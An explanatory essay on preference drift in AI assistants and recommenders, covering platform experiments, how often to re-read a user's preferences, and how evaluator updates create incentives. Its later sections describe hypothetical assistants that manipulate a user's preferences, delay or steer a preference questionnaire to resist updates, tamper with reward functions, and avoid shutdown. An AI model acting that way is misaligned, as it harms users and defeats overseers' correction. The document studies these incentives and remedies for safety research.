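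### Automated accounts that follow real viewers

Other researchers have used bots to compare what people choose with what a recommender would choose for them. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) started from the browsing records of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022 and selected 125 viewing histories, deliberately including many from heavy viewers of far-right channels.

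For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube would treat them as the same kind of viewer. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations. One picked the top video in the sidebar, one picked a random video from the sidebar, and one picked a random video from the homepage.

On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the bot that copied the person. The estimated baseline gap ranged from 0.016 for random sidebar videos to 0.047 for homepage videos, on a scale where the standard deviation across videos was 0.08. The gap was larger for people who had watched more far-right content. In another experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. After they had watched roughly 30 moderate videos, the sidebar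 had almost stopped recommending far-right videos. The homepage took longer to adjust.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing habits mostly reflect people's own preferences and that popular accounts overstate manipulation by algorithms. Their results are good evidence that YouTube does not steer its average viewer towards increasingly partisan videos, at least since it changed its algorithm in 2019, but much weaker evidence about induced drift.

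A bot has no preferences for YouTube to change, whereas years of recommendations may have helped form the real person's. The design nevertheless counts the whole gap between her viewing and the recommendations as her own preference. The 30 videos measure how quickly the recommender adjusts to a new viewing pattern, not how long a person takes to change her mind. The bots show what the recommender would serve without Ruth, so they don't provide an estimate of natural drift, which is how her preferences would change without the recommender.

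The experiment also compressed several months of viewing into two or three days and covered only desktop users. Hosseinmardi and colleagues acknowledge that the results might have been different at normal speed.

### What the control group still contains

A control group's change is exogenous drift only if the system hasn't influenced that group. What people see in a chronological feed still depends on whom they follow and who posts most often. The trial on X showed that an algorithm can influence whom people follow, so a user's chronological feed may still reflect recommendations she received long ago.

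Control users also talk to people who use the system. In the illustrative case of the 4,000 customers, suppose 0.05 of the newspaper group's 0.20 came from friends who had the assistant. The exogenous drift would then be 0.15, and the assistant would have caused 0.15 of the other group's 0.30. The experiment would still measure only 0.10 and miss a third of the induced drift. Stray and colleagues expect their own effects to be larger if a platform changed the feed for everyone, partly because less polarized users would share less polarizing posts. Journalists and politicians might also change what they write to suit the new ranking, and an experiment on a small share of users can't measure that.

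Past exposure causes a different error. If everyone in the trial had already used the assistant for three years, both groups would start with any lasting changes it had caused, so switching it off for half of them would measure only the effect of further use. Gauthier and colleagues note that stronger interventions have had political effects. In a 2018 experiment, political polarization fell when people left Facebook altogether. But leaving Facebook removes friends' posts and news as well as the algorithm, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recommendations.

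Designers can avoid some of these problems by randomly assigning new users when they sign up. Assigning whole towns or groups of friends together would reduce the influence of exposed users on the control group, but would require many more participants for the same precision.

### Clicks, attitudes and values

All the studies in this table used real platforms. The last measured automated accounts, while the others measured people.

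| Study | What the researchers measured | Duration | Difference from the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hohnhold and colleagues | Clicks on search ads | Usually about three months | Large enough on phones for Google to halve its mobile ads |
| Guess and colleagues | Political attitudes after switching the algorithm off | Three months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Views on policy and news after switching the algorithm on | Seven weeks | 0.12 standard deviations |
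| Gauthier and colleagues | Views on policy and news after switching the algorithm off | Seven weeks | None detected |
| Stray and colleagues | Affective polarization under alternative rankings | Up to six months | 0.027 standard deviations lower |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues | Partisanship of videos that bots watched | 60 videos | Less partisan when bots followed recommendations |

None of these outcomes directly measures basic values such as security or benevolence. Ranking policy priorities comes closest, but a feed that makes crime look more common can move crime up someone's list without changing her values. The effects detected on X were on views about policy and current events, not on party identification. Party identification may be harder to influence, or it may take longer than seven weeks to change.

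How much this matters depends on what the evaluator contains. Ruth's evaluator learned from choices of articles and purchases, so changes in her clicks and her views on current events could affect it even if her basic values stayed the same.

### How natural and induced drift compare

These experiments provide better evidence about induced drift than about its size relative to natural drift. Gauthier and colleagues asked about policy and current events only at the end, so they could estimate induced drift by comparing the two groups, but they could not estimate natural drift by measuring how far the control group's views had moved during the seven weeks.

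Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5-degree reduction in affective polarization with the trend in the United States, where it has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past four decades. Their reduction would reverse about two and a half years of that rise. Over six months, the same trend would add 0.3 degrees, a fifth of the effect they measured.

Induced drift is not necessarily five times as large as natural drift. The trend is a population average, and the survey panels show that individuals can change much more than the average does. The trend may also include the influence of social media itself. To compare the two properly, researchers would have to report the control group's change over the same months and on the same questions, including how much individuals varied.

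In these experiments, changing a feed has usually had little or no detectable effect on average political attitudes over periods of seven weeks to six months, although switching on X's algorithm shifted some attitudes by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Nobody has used the experiments to establish which kind of drift is larger, even over those periods.

### From months to years

Whether a small effect stays small depends on how it builds up. The curves that Hohnhold and colleagues observed suggest one simple form for the effect after t months:

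effect(t) = L × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

Here L is the level at which the effect settles, in standard deviations, and τ sets how long that takes. As an illustration, suppose a fast influence has L = 0.025 and τ = 1 month, and a slow one has L = 0.3 and τ = 36 months. After three months, both have reached about 0.024, so a trial with a standard error of 0.02 would probably report a null result for either. After five years, the fast influence is still at about 0.025, while the slow one has reached 0.24.

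Some evidence points to the fast pattern. Clicking on ads settled at new levels, and Stray and colleagues suspect that their trial had also reached an equilibrium, because industry experience suggests that users adjust to a new algorithm within about three months. They also mention an earlier experiment on X in which ten days of re-ranking reduced the partisan gap by 2.1 degrees, more than their own trial did in up to six months. The two experiments changed the feed in different ways, but they don't show effects growing with time.

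These arguments mostly concern how people respond immediately to their feed. People's politics may also change more slowly, as they follow new accounts, make new friends and drop old ones. Three months might be enough for Ruth to get used to a new feed but not to acquire a different circle of friends. Effects can also fade, so a positive result after seven weeks is no more reliable than a null result for predicting year five.

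Some companies already keep a *holdout group*, a set of users who get none of the changes the company is testing on everybody else, and they can use it to run longer tests. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes using Facebook's holdout group for a nine-year experiment on ads, which ran that long partly because users can take a while to adjust. A similar group for recommendations could reveal slow changes that a three-month trial would miss. Facebook would revise its algorithm many times in nine years, so the result couldn't be credited to any one version, but the combined effect is more relevant to someone like Ruth, who gets every update. The company would have to survey both groups regularly about the preferences its evaluator uses, and keep track of people who leave, since their preferences may have changed most.

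## Periodic re-anchoring: how often to update, and whether it helps

Ruth's designers don't have to know what changed her preferences to update the evaluator. They can repeat their questions every so often and use her new answers. But for each update, Ruth spends an evening answering a few hundred questions, and somebody has to check the new preference model before the system uses it to spend her money. The designers therefore have to weigh this effort against the losses that build up between updates.

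We assume for now that the assistant has no effect on Ruth's preferences. (If it does, it can also influence the next reading, which is a separate problem.) Her figures are again illustrative and use the units of the earlier drift model, in which an assistant that knew her current preferences would be worth 1 unit a month.

### Choosing the interval

Suppose each reading is exact and costs c, and the designers take one every τ months. If Ruth's preferences follow a random walk, she loses kσ²t in month t after a reading, which adds up to kσ²τ²/2 by the next one. Per month, the readings and the staleness together cost

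c/τ + kσ²τ/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is smallest where its derivative, −c/τ² + kσ²/2, equals zero, which gives

τ* = √(2c/(kσ²))

Under steady drift, the loss between readings is kv²τ³/3 and the monthly cost is c/τ + kv²τ²/3. The same method gives

τ* = (3c/(2kv²))^(1/3)

Setting c = 1 means that taking a reading loses as much value as a month of perfect assistance provides. With the earlier values of kσ² = 0.02 and kv² = 0.0004, the best interval between readings is 10 months for the random walk and about 15.5 months for steady drift.

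| Months between readings | Monthly cost, random walk | Monthly cost, steady drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 15.5 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

Monthly readings would cancel out the assistant's entire value to Ruth. At the best interval between readings, she keeps 0.8 units of value a month under the random walk and 0.9 under steady drift, for as long as the assistant runs. With a frozen evaluator, the assistant would start doing harm at month 50.

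The table also suggests that the interval needn't be exactly right. If designers choose the best interval for the wrong kind of drift, they lose only about 0.02 units a month. The kind of drift matters little when they update the evaluator about once a year, although it made an enormous difference to an evaluator frozen for eight years.

The stakes matter more. If the assistant manages Ruth's pension and k is four times as large, the best interval falls to 5 months under the random walk and to just under 10 under steady drift. If k is a hundredth as large, as it might be for her taste in fonts, the random-walk interval is 100 months. Repeating the whole questionnaire on one schedule would therefore be wasteful. The designers could ask about money twice a year and probably wouldn't need to ask about fonts again.

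### When another reading isn't worth taking

Re-anchoring can also waste effort. Suppose Ruth's preferences fluctuate around a usual level, and the designers already know that level from averaging many of her answers. They can take an exact new reading to learn how far she currently is from that level, but this information becomes less useful as she returns to it. After t months, the reading reduces her monthly loss by ks²e^(−2λt), compared with using her usual level. With the earlier values of ks² = 0.15 and λ = 0.1, the total saving is 0.15 ÷ 0.2 = 0.75 units. The reading costs 1 unit, so the designers should not take it.

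If designers ignored this and replaced the evaluator with a new exact reading every ten months, she would lose 0.21 units a month to staleness and the readings themselves, compared with 0.15 if they left the evaluator at her usual level. Most survey attitudes seem to behave roughly like this over a few years, so for those, designers would do better to average several early readings and then check only occasionally for lasting change.

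### Weighing a noisy reading against the old estimate

Real readings are noisy, so a new one can be worse than the estimate it replaces.

Let r be the expected squared error of a reading, multiplied by k so that it is in units of monthly loss, and let q be the error that drift adds between readings. Take r = 0.1 and q = 0.2, which is ten months of the random walk. If the designers simply adopt each new reading, the evaluator's error just after an update is always 0.1. A *Kalman filter*, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity from noisy measurements, moves the old estimate only part of the way:

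new estimate = old estimate + w × (reading − old estimate)

If p is the error just after the previous update, drift raises it to p + q by the time of the next reading. The best weight is then

w = (p + q) ÷ (p + q + r)

and the error after the update is w × r. Over repeated updates, p settles at the value that satisfies p² + qp − qr = 0. Here that is about 0.073, with a weight of about 0.73 on the new reading. If the old estimate of Ruth's support for military spending was 0.50 and she now answers 0.80, the evaluator moves to 0.72.

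An error of 0.073 isn't much better than 0.1, because after ten months of drift the old estimate is so poor that discarding it does little harm. The filter matters much more when readings are small and frequent. Suppose Ruth answers 30 questions every month instead of 300 every ten months. With a tenth of the questions, each reading has ten times the error, so r = 1, while a month of drift adds only 0.02. If the designers adopt each reading outright, she loses 1 unit a month to noise alone, which is the whole value of the assistant. Her news and shopping would change sharply every month because of a few careless answers.

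A filter gives each of these small readings a weight of only 0.13. The average loss from noise and staleness is then 0.14 a month, compared with 0.17 for the large readings with a filter. So asking a few questions often is the better plan as long as the designers filter the answers, but it works very badly otherwise. However, if the war shifts her views overnight, the evaluator takes about five months to move halfway to her new views.

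To set the weight, the designers need to know how noisy Ruth's answers are and how fast her preferences drift. They can estimate both by repeating questions, though only roughly for one person. If they mistake noise for drift, the weight will be too high and the evaluator will change with her moods. The calculation also assumes that errors in different answers are independent. If Ruth always answers on Sunday evenings, when she is dreading work, her answers will share a bias that filtering can't remove.

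### Updating only when something has changed

If designers question Ruth on a fixed schedule, they will sometimes ask when nothing has changed and sometimes miss a large change for months. They could instead update the evaluator when her preferences have changed by a set amount. In control engineering, Åström and Bernhardsson (2002) show in *Comparison of Riemann and Lebesgue sampling for first order stochastic systems* that, for some simple systems, sampling only when measurements pass certain limits works better than sampling at regular intervals.

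Suppose Ruth's preferences follow a one-dimensional random walk, and the designers watch them continuously and update the evaluator whenever the gap reaches a in either direction. Updates then come every a²/σ² months on average, and the mean squared gap is a²/6. If the designers choose a so that the average interval is τ months, then a² = σ²τ and the mean squared gap is σ²τ/6, compared with σ²τ/2 for a fixed schedule. The trigger therefore cuts the mean squared gap to a third at the same average update frequency. With an average of ten months between updates, Ruth's average monthly loss from staleness falls from 0.10 to 0.033.

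Ruth is unlikely to see anything like this improvement. Åström and Bernhardsson (2003), in *Systems with Lebesgue sampling*, note that event-based sampling is natural with many digital sensors, such as encoders, which report the position of a moving part. No similar sensor exists for values, so designers learn what Ruth values by asking her or interpreting what she does, and both methods give them occasional, noisy evidence.

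The calculation also penalizes updates but not observation. The reverse would suit Ruth better, because a computer can refit her preference model quickly, while finding out what she wants takes up her evening. If the designers could observe her preferences continuously without burdening her, they would have little reason to let the evaluator go out of date. A trigger makes more sense for a general chatbot, because retraining and testing the model may cost far more than regularly questioning a sample of its users.

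A short regular check could partly replace continuous observation. Suppose Ruth answers 30 of her day-one questions each month, and the designers take a full reading if eight or more answers have changed. In the earlier illustration, noise alone changed 12 per cent of her answers, which would cause a false alarm in about 2 per cent of months. After a year's drift, when 15 per cent of answers differ, each check would have only a 7 per cent chance of triggering a full reading. After five years' drift, when 25 per cent differ, the chance would be about half. The check would therefore catch a large change within a few months but usually miss a year of ordinary drift, so the designers would still need scheduled full readings.

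Ruth can also tell the assistant that she has had a baby. Asking about recent life events takes almost no effort, and the designers would know from the answer when to ask about money again. The question wouldn't help with cycling, since people rarely announce that they are getting bored.

### Giving old judgments less weight

A filter that gives each new reading a constant weight w multiplies the influence of every older reading by 1 − w at each update. Designers can discount old data in a similar way when they train a language model. *Direct preference optimization* trains the model directly on people's choices between replies, without first fitting a separate reward model, so the stored choices serve as the evaluator. Son and colleagues propose a version that multiplies each choice's weight by γ for every time step of its age. At γ = 0.95, the value they used in several experiments, a choice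 loses half its weight in about 13.5 steps.

The analysis divides the error into a learning term, from limited data, and a tracking term, from drift. Discounting old data more heavily tracks change better but leaves less data to learn from. On one dataset with no simulated drift, the method matched ordinary training, so the discount did no visible harm there. In a small artificial test, discarding everything older than a fixed window eventually gave similar accuracy but took more training.

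Choosing γ is hard in practice. In the artificial test, a wide range of values gave nearly the same results. But in another experiment, the simulated judgments switched from favoring helpfulness to favoring safety, and the researchers calculated γ from the date of the switch. A company would have to estimate that date, and might not know that preferences had switched. The method also updates the model only once, during training. Son and colleagues acknowledge that people who use the model later get one aligned with past preferences.

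Bui and Huynh instead let an agent infer its user's current preferences from its last L steps. Under their assumptions, the expected error is at most

A/√L + (L + 1)ρ/√2

where A measures the noise and ρ is the fraction of the way that preferences move towards a newly drawn target at each step. If A is 1 and ρ is 0.01, for example, the best history is about 17 steps long and the bound is 0.37. With 4 steps it is 0.54 and with 100 steps 0.81.

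The agent also receives a stated preference, which may be out of date, and gives more weight to the inferred preference when the inference has low uncertainty. A filter's weight depends on uncertainty in much the same way, but here a neural network learns to estimate the uncertainty. In simulated control tasks with drifting preferences, the agent scored higher than every rival on every task for which the paper reports drift results. Bui and Huynh assume that recent history contains enough information to identify the preferences, and they do not explore real-world deployment. A simulated robot's history includes its measured performance on each objective, but Ruth's assistant has no comparable record of how well it has served her wish for safety.

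### A frozen model against updated ones

*PEARL* compares a frozen model with several updated ones using ratings from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 participants scored replies from 21 language models. For each conversation, a small neural network chose one of four replies for a user and received only that user's rating of the chosen reply. The researchers simulated drift by reversing some users' ratings after the initial training.

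The table shows average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, after ten passes through the conversations. The *greedy* model learns from new ratings and always picks the reply with the highest predicted rating. PEARL, the paper's method, also tries replies with uncertain predicted ratings, especially for users whose ratings it has been predicting badly.

| Users with reversed ratings | Frozen | Greedy, updated | PEARL, updated | Random choice |
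|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.664 | 0.684 | 0.681 | 0.554 |
| 25% | 0.604 | 0.631 | 0.651 | 0.548 |
| 50% | 0.541 | 0.601 | 0.641 | 0.542 |
| 75% | 0.480 | 0.621 | 0.667 | 0.537 |

When three quarters of the users had their preferences reversed, random replies would have served people better than the frozen model's choices. Updating helped in every row, even when nobody's preferences had changed, presumably because the model hadn't learned everything about the users in its initial training.

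These gains would be harder to get in practice than the ten passes suggest. Each pass replayed the same conversations, and users had only about 3.3 interactions each on average. With half the users reversed, the frozen and greedy models both scored 0.541 after the first pass and PEARL scored 0.544, so one round of feedback had made almost no difference. With three quarters reversed, PEARL was already 4.7 points ahead of the greedy model after that pass. Real users would have to supply new ratings, and their preferences might have changed again by the time they had done so.

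The results are better evidence about what to forget. Someone who starts to prefer detailed answers to short ones probably still wants them to be accurate. PEARL is therefore designed to lower its certainty only about the kinds of prediction that have gone wrong. With half the users reversed, a method that used only the latest 1,000 interactions scored 0.560, well below the greedy model. Another method discarded all its accumulated certainty whenever the average error across users passed a threshold, and its best version scored 0.621. This suggests that the designers should keep what they know about Ruth's taste in novels after she has a baby.

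PEARL also has a trigger, restoring uncertainty only after a prediction misses by more than that user's recent average. The trigger fired in about 40 per cent of interactions but added very little, and most of the benefit came from restoring uncertainty in the right places. When the researchers removed the trigger and restored uncertainty after every interaction, the score fell only from 0.641 to 0.637. When they stopped restoring uncertainty at all, it fell to 0.616.

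In the gradual test, the ratings of three quarters of the users moved towards their opposites over three passes and then stayed there.

| Method | Pass 1 | Pass 3 | Pass 5 | Pass 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL | 0.648 | 0.595 | 0.589 | 0.641 |
| Same method without restored uncertainty | 0.627 | 0.589 | 0.583 | 0.639 |
| Greedy | 0.664 | 0.603 | 0.570 | 0.605 |

The greedy model was ahead at passes 1 and 3, while preferences were still changing. PEARL's extra exploration helped only after preferences had settled. By pass 10, restoring uncertainty added 0.2 points, compared with 2.5 points in the test where half the users' preferences reversed abruptly.

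The researchers didn't test drift that continues at a constant rate, because they consider it unrealistic and expect preferences to stabilize after a transition period. That may be true after the birth of a baby, but it is less convincing for the slow changes in attitudes that long survey panels find throughout adult life. If preferences never settle, the greedy model's early lead might last, and this experiment can't rule that out.

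### Asking real people again

In all of these experiments, researchers created the drift themselves. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* is closer to re-anchoring with real people, but it only collects new judgments and doesn't update any model with them.

In a two-week trial, a browser extension prompted people to rate a chatbot conversation again when it found an email on the same topic that shared enough words with the conversation. On average, the second rating came 44 hours after the first. Participants changed 40 of their trust ratings, lowering 32 of them. Trust was the only one of the five qualities compared that showed a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), and this is weak evidence because the researchers ran five tests on eight people.

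Two days is too short to measure drift, but the trial supports asking people to judge an answer after they have acted on it, when they know more about how good it was.

The email trigger has some of the same problems as other triggers. It can detect that Ruth has bought a bicycle but not that she has stopped wanting one, and it missed conversations that participants had on their phones. The researchers don't assume that the later rating is the correct one. To use both the earlier and later ratings, designers would still have to decide how much weight to give each. They can't rely on a filter to choose the weights, because it treats both ratings as noisy measurements of the same preference.

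None of this shows that periodic re-anchoring improves results for real people over years. A direct test would update the evaluators of randomly chosen users every year, leave the other users' evaluators unchanged, and then ask both groups of users to judge what their assistants had done for them.

### What counts as an update in practice

A company can re-anchor when it replaces its model. The Anthropic models were retired 12 to 16 months after their dates, which happens to be close to the best intervals calculated for Ruth. But replacing a model doesn't necessarily involve a new reading of people's preferences, since the new model may learn from old judgments.

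When a developer revises its written principles, the revision re-anchors the evaluator only if it draws on new evidence of what people want. Developers can have other good reasons for a revision, such as clarifying an ambiguous rule, complying with a new law or reacting to an embarrassing answer. To tell whether a revision re-anchors the evaluator, outsiders would need to know when people gave the judgments behind the current version, who those people were, and how much weight the older judgments still carry, none of which the release date shows.

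## What re-anchoring does to the system's incentives

The calculations about when to update Ruth's evaluator assumed that her assistant doesn't affect her preferences. If it does, updating can bring back the incentive to change them, which freezing the evaluator had removed. By the time the designers measure her preferences again, Ruth has spent months with the assistant, so her answers partly reflect what it has shown her. The designers use those answers to score the assistant from then on. An assistant that plans beyond the new measurement can therefore raise its later scores by changing Ruth's preferences beforehand.

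Suppose the assistant can make Ruth slightly easier to please. It loses 2 units of reward by doing this, because for a while it has to show her articles she doesn't want. The designers update the evaluator in month 10, and from then on the change earns the assistant an extra 0.05 units a month. If it plans 60 months ahead, it expects to gain 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 units, which is more than the 2 it loses. If it plans only as far as the update, it expects to lose 2 units and gain nothing. With a frozen evaluator, it would lose 2 units however far ahead it planned.

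The assistant breaks even on a 50-month plan, with 10 months to reach the update and 40 to make up the loss. Since the loss happens once and the gain recurs every month, a long enough plan makes almost any lasting influence worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for agents scored by the person's approval at each step. Their result covers a simple case with no randomness, where the person has two possible states of mind and can't return to the first after entering the second. If the average score per step can be higher after the influence than it could ever be without it, influence becomes the best policy once the planning horizon is long enough.

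Updating more often doesn't remove the incentive. If the designers updated in month 1 instead of month 10, the assistant's gain would start sooner and total 59 × 0.05 = 2.95. Further updates reduce the gain only if the influence fades. If Ruth were back to normal by a second reading in month 20, the assistant would have gained just 0.5.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, give a hypothetical example with the same structure. A robot at a concert decides who gets an "18 and over" wristband. Later it works at the bar, where it earns a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Humans check one customer in a hundred and penalize the robot for mistakes. Its expected reward is about 0.50 points per customer if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, and 0.99 if it gives them to everyone. The robot's later reward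 depends on who it gave wristbands to earlier, much as the assistant's later reward depends on answers it has helped to shape.

### Three ways to plan for an update

Whether an agent gains by influencing a reading of human preferences depends on which evaluator it uses to score the future and which one it expects to follow then. Everitt and colleagues analyze three kinds of agent in a gridworld where a user can correct a reward function that wrongly favors rocks over diamonds.

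A standard agent scores each future step by whichever evaluator will be in place then. In the grid, it does best by changing the reward function so that both rocks and diamonds earn points, then collecting everything. For an assistant, the equivalent is making Ruth easier to please.

The other two agents score the whole future by today's evaluator, so they gain nothing by making Ruth easier to please. But one of them takes into account that it will act on different instructions after the update. Suppose Ruth is tiring of cycling, and an accurate reading of her preferences in month 10 would lead the assistant to drop the race reports. If that change scores 0.05 a month lower by today's evaluator, it loses 2.5 over the remaining 50 months, and the assistant would accept a loss of 2 to prevent it. It could resist the update by delaying the questionnaire, or steer it by showing her the year's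 most exciting races the week before, so that she answers as she did on day one.

The third agent ignores future changes to its evaluator, so it expects the same score whatever the reading is and won't give up anything to influence it.

| Agent | Evaluator it uses to score month 30 | Evaluator it expects to follow in month 30 | What it gains by shaping the reading in month 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The one in place in month 30 | The one in place in month 30 | 2.5, if Ruth becomes easier to please |
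| Considers future changes | Today's | The one in place in month 30 | 2.5, if Ruth's answers stay the same |
| Ignores future changes | Today's | Today's | 0 |

Designers may choose between the last two without realizing it. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some variants of SARSA, an algorithm that values an action by what the agent actually does next, may naturally consider future changes. Q-learning, which values an action by the best thing the agent could do next, may naturally ignore them. Ignoring changes also has a drawback, since the agent has no reason to protect the evaluator from accidents. For example, the assistant would not stop Ruth's nephew from filling in the questionnaire as a joke.

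The third agent has no incentive to change its future evaluator, but it may still have one to change Ruth. Like the *Overcooked* robot that kept its partner away from the onions, it can gain by changing how she behaves if today's evaluator would score the new behavior highly, even though it gains nothing by changing her answers to the questionnaire.

### Influence that nobody planned

An assistant can also change Ruth without gaining anything by it. Suppose its ordinary behavior shifts her support for military spending by β a month. If the designers update the standard every τ months, each update accepts a shift of βτ. Over H months there are H/τ updates, so the total is βτ × H/τ = βH, whatever the interval. If β is 0.005, her support has shifted by 0.3 after five years. The designers may have accepted this in six steps of 0.05 or in sixty of 0.005, and either way each step would be easy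 to mistake for noise. As with the stepwise baseline for side effects, each update treats all earlier influence as part of the normal course of events.

In practice, β may depend on the updates. Suppose the assistant always shows Ruth 0.05 more defence coverage than the evaluator calls for, perhaps because publishers produce so much of it, and each month she moves a tenth of the way towards what she sees. With a frozen evaluator, the coverage stays where it is, and she stops once she has moved 0.05. With monthly updates, the coverage moves ahead of her each time, so she moves 0.005 a month, or 0.3 over five years. With updates every ten months, she moves about 0.2 over the same period. In this version, longer intervals do reduce the total, and freezing the evaluator limits it to a sixth of what monthly updates allow.

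A remedy that only stops the assistant from profiting by its influence leaves β as it was.

### Why retraining may not undo the influence

Carroll and colleagues argue that later readings need not reveal harmful influence, so the designers may not know to correct it. They use *reward lock-in* to mean a system keeping someone in a set of preferences that the person would not naturally have kept. Periodic retraining may not end it, because the person may ask for more of the same. If the designers question Bob again after his conversion, his answers will favor conspiracy material, and the agent will keep providing it.

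An appendix to their paper examines something close to the extreme case of re-anchoring, though it doesn't model retraining. Its agent plans afresh from the person's current preferences at every step, essentially like Everitt and colleagues' agent that ignores future changes. This agent leaves the unhappy Derek alone and gives ordinary news to readers disillusioned by clickbait, but it keeps showing Bob conspiracies. If Diana has somehow become energetic, it also keeps nudging her to exercise, which she now appreciates. Updating to current preferences therefore corrects influence that people come to dislike but maintains influence that they come to like, whether or not it was good for them.

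Less frequent readings would be worse for Bob. If the designers read his preferences only every ten steps and he recovers by chance between readings, the agent keeps acting on the last reading and converts him again at the next step. The designers detect his recovery only if they take a reading at the step when it happens, which is about one time in ten if he is equally likely to recover at any step.

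The objection has limits. Carroll and colleagues say only that retraining wouldn't necessarily be sufficient, and they support this with constructed examples, not measurements of people. Bob returns to his original preferences as soon as the agent does nothing, so the designers could easily solve his case by switching the agent off for one step before each reading. A pause of a few weeks might also remove some of the assistant's influence on Ruth, though it would do little about lasting changes, such as new friends or new accounts she follows.

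### Planning only to the next update

In the opening example, the incentive disappears if the assistant plans only to month 10. The plan has to end on the date of the reading. An assistant that always plans ten months ahead still has the incentive, because in month 9 its plan already extends nine months past the update.

An agent that plans only up to a fixed date has no incentive to consider what happens afterwards. In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, the policy that scores best on users' approval at each step shows them news until the final step and then clickbait, because their disillusionment comes too late to lower the score. Ruth's assistant might do something similar in the last week before each update. It would also place little value on a language course or a boiler that pays for itself in three years.

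Shortening an agent's planning horizon can even create an incentive to influence people. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which influencing a person first lowers the agent's reward, then raises it by an amount that shrinks with every step. An agent that plans 6 to 15 steps ahead does best by influencing the person, while one that plans 16 or more does best by leaving them alone. Designers who cut the horizon from 20 steps to 10 to prevent influence would therefore create an incentive for it.

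The remedy also depends on no other part of the development process selecting for effects beyond the update. In population-based training, which accelerated drift in the simulated news recommender, the outer loop copies both the parameters and the training settings of the most successful systems. Krueger and colleagues point out that it can therefore select directly for parameters that change users. This could happen even if each assistant plans only ten months ahead. Limiting how far ahead an assistant plans also doesn't remove influence that is rewarded immediately or that nobody planned.

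### Reading people the system hasn't reached

The designers could instead take the new reading from people who don't use the assistant, such as the control group in an experiment. Ruth's answers would then have no effect on the scores, so the assistant would gain nothing by shaping them. If the control group resembles her and lives through the same events, the evaluator will reflect the effects of the war but not β.

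Using a control group assumes that the assistant's influence doesn't reach it through friends, journalists or other users. It also requires some people to go without the assistant for years. The designers learn only how people like Ruth have changed on average. To find out that Ruth herself has tired of cycling, they have to ask her, and if they use her answer, the assistant again has an incentive to influence her.

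The assistant still changes Ruth under this arrangement. After five years at 0.005 a month, she would be 0.3 away from the evaluator's estimate of her, even if the control group were a perfect match. That gap is correct if the assistant misled her, but undesirable if she changed because it taught her statistics.

Armstrong and O'Rourke use a related method on the robot at the concert. They count a drink sale only if a human happened to check the customer's ID, and they score it by the customer's real age. The robot can't predict which customers will be checked, and a wristband doesn't change a customer's age, so its best policy is to give wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. Surprise interviews with randomly chosen users would not protect Ruth as well, because an interviewer would discover her current preferences, which the assistant can change, whereas the robot can't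 change anyone's age.

### Subtracting the estimated influence

If the designers estimate how much the assistant has changed Ruth, they can subtract that estimate from each reading. Suppose they put β at 0.004 when it is 0.005. The evaluator then accepts only 0.001 × 60 = 0.06 over five years, instead of 0.3.

A rough correction can also remove a planned gain. In the opening example, the assistant gains 2.5 from influence and gives up 2 to exert it, so influence becomes a net loss once the correction cancels more than a fifth of its effect. But this assumes the correction works equally well on every kind of influence. If the designers' estimate of influence covers the articles but not the order in which the assistant presents them, an assistant that plans ahead will do best by exerting influence through the order. The correction therefore leaves in place any influence the estimate misses,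 and training would tend to favor that kind.

Re-anchoring can also discard feedback the designers ought to hear. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent following a counterfactual reward function may ignore a real update if the user wouldn't have made it under the safe policy. Suppose the assistant books Ruth a miserable cycling holiday and she says she never wants another. She wouldn't have felt this way without the assistant, so a strict correction would remove her complaint as induced drift.

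As a safeguard, Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agents they study ignore future changes to the *procedure* that produces their evaluator. The designers could then replace a faulty correction without giving an agent a reason to stop them, but they would still have to notice the fault.

### Compensating the agent for the update

Another approach is to make the agent indifferent to what the reading turns out to be. Armstrong and O'Rourke add a one-time correction to the agent's reward when it switches from an old reward function R to a new one R′:

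correction = expected future reward if it kept R − expected future reward under R′

Suppose the assistant expects 1 unit a month for the remaining 50 months if it keeps the old evaluator. The table shows what happens after three possible readings, again with illustrative numbers.

| Reading in month 10 | Expected reward under the new evaluator | Correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth is as easy to please as before | 50 | 0 | 50 |
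| Ruth is easier to please | 52.5 | −2.5 | 50 |
| Ruth is harder to please | 45 | +5 | 50 |

The total is always 50, so the assistant would lose the 2 units it spent making her easier to please. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that, with this correction, the agent acts optimally for R before the switch and for R′ afterwards.

The proof assumes that the agent knows and uses a correct model of the world, and nobody has such a model of Ruth. The arrangement is also unstable, because the agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting the correction. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest leaving a small share of the new reward uncancelled to make it more stable. If that share is 1 per cent, the assistant would gain 0.01 × 2.5 = 0.025 in reward by making Ruth easier to please, far less than it would lose.

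The system's incentives depend on how its compensation is calculated. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers an AI system that humans can shut down with a button. In one naive version, the compensation equals the value the system would expect once it reached the point where humans might press the button. The system may still do better by avoiding that point. If the compensation instead equals the value the system would expect from avoiding shutdown, the system can be exactly indifferent, and its choice of action is often undefined.

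Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, addresses both problems by letting the agent refuse updates freely and then rewarding it for accepting them. For each action, the agent receives the total reward it predicts it would get under its original goal if it refused the update, plus a small bonus if it accepts. It therefore has nothing to gain from giving up reward to prevent updates, and accepting always scores slightly better than refusing. The bonus is for accepting updates when they come, not for causing them. In one of Hudson's simulated grids, agents that instead earned a large reward for each update often passed up ripe fruit to go after supervised fruit that would trigger one.

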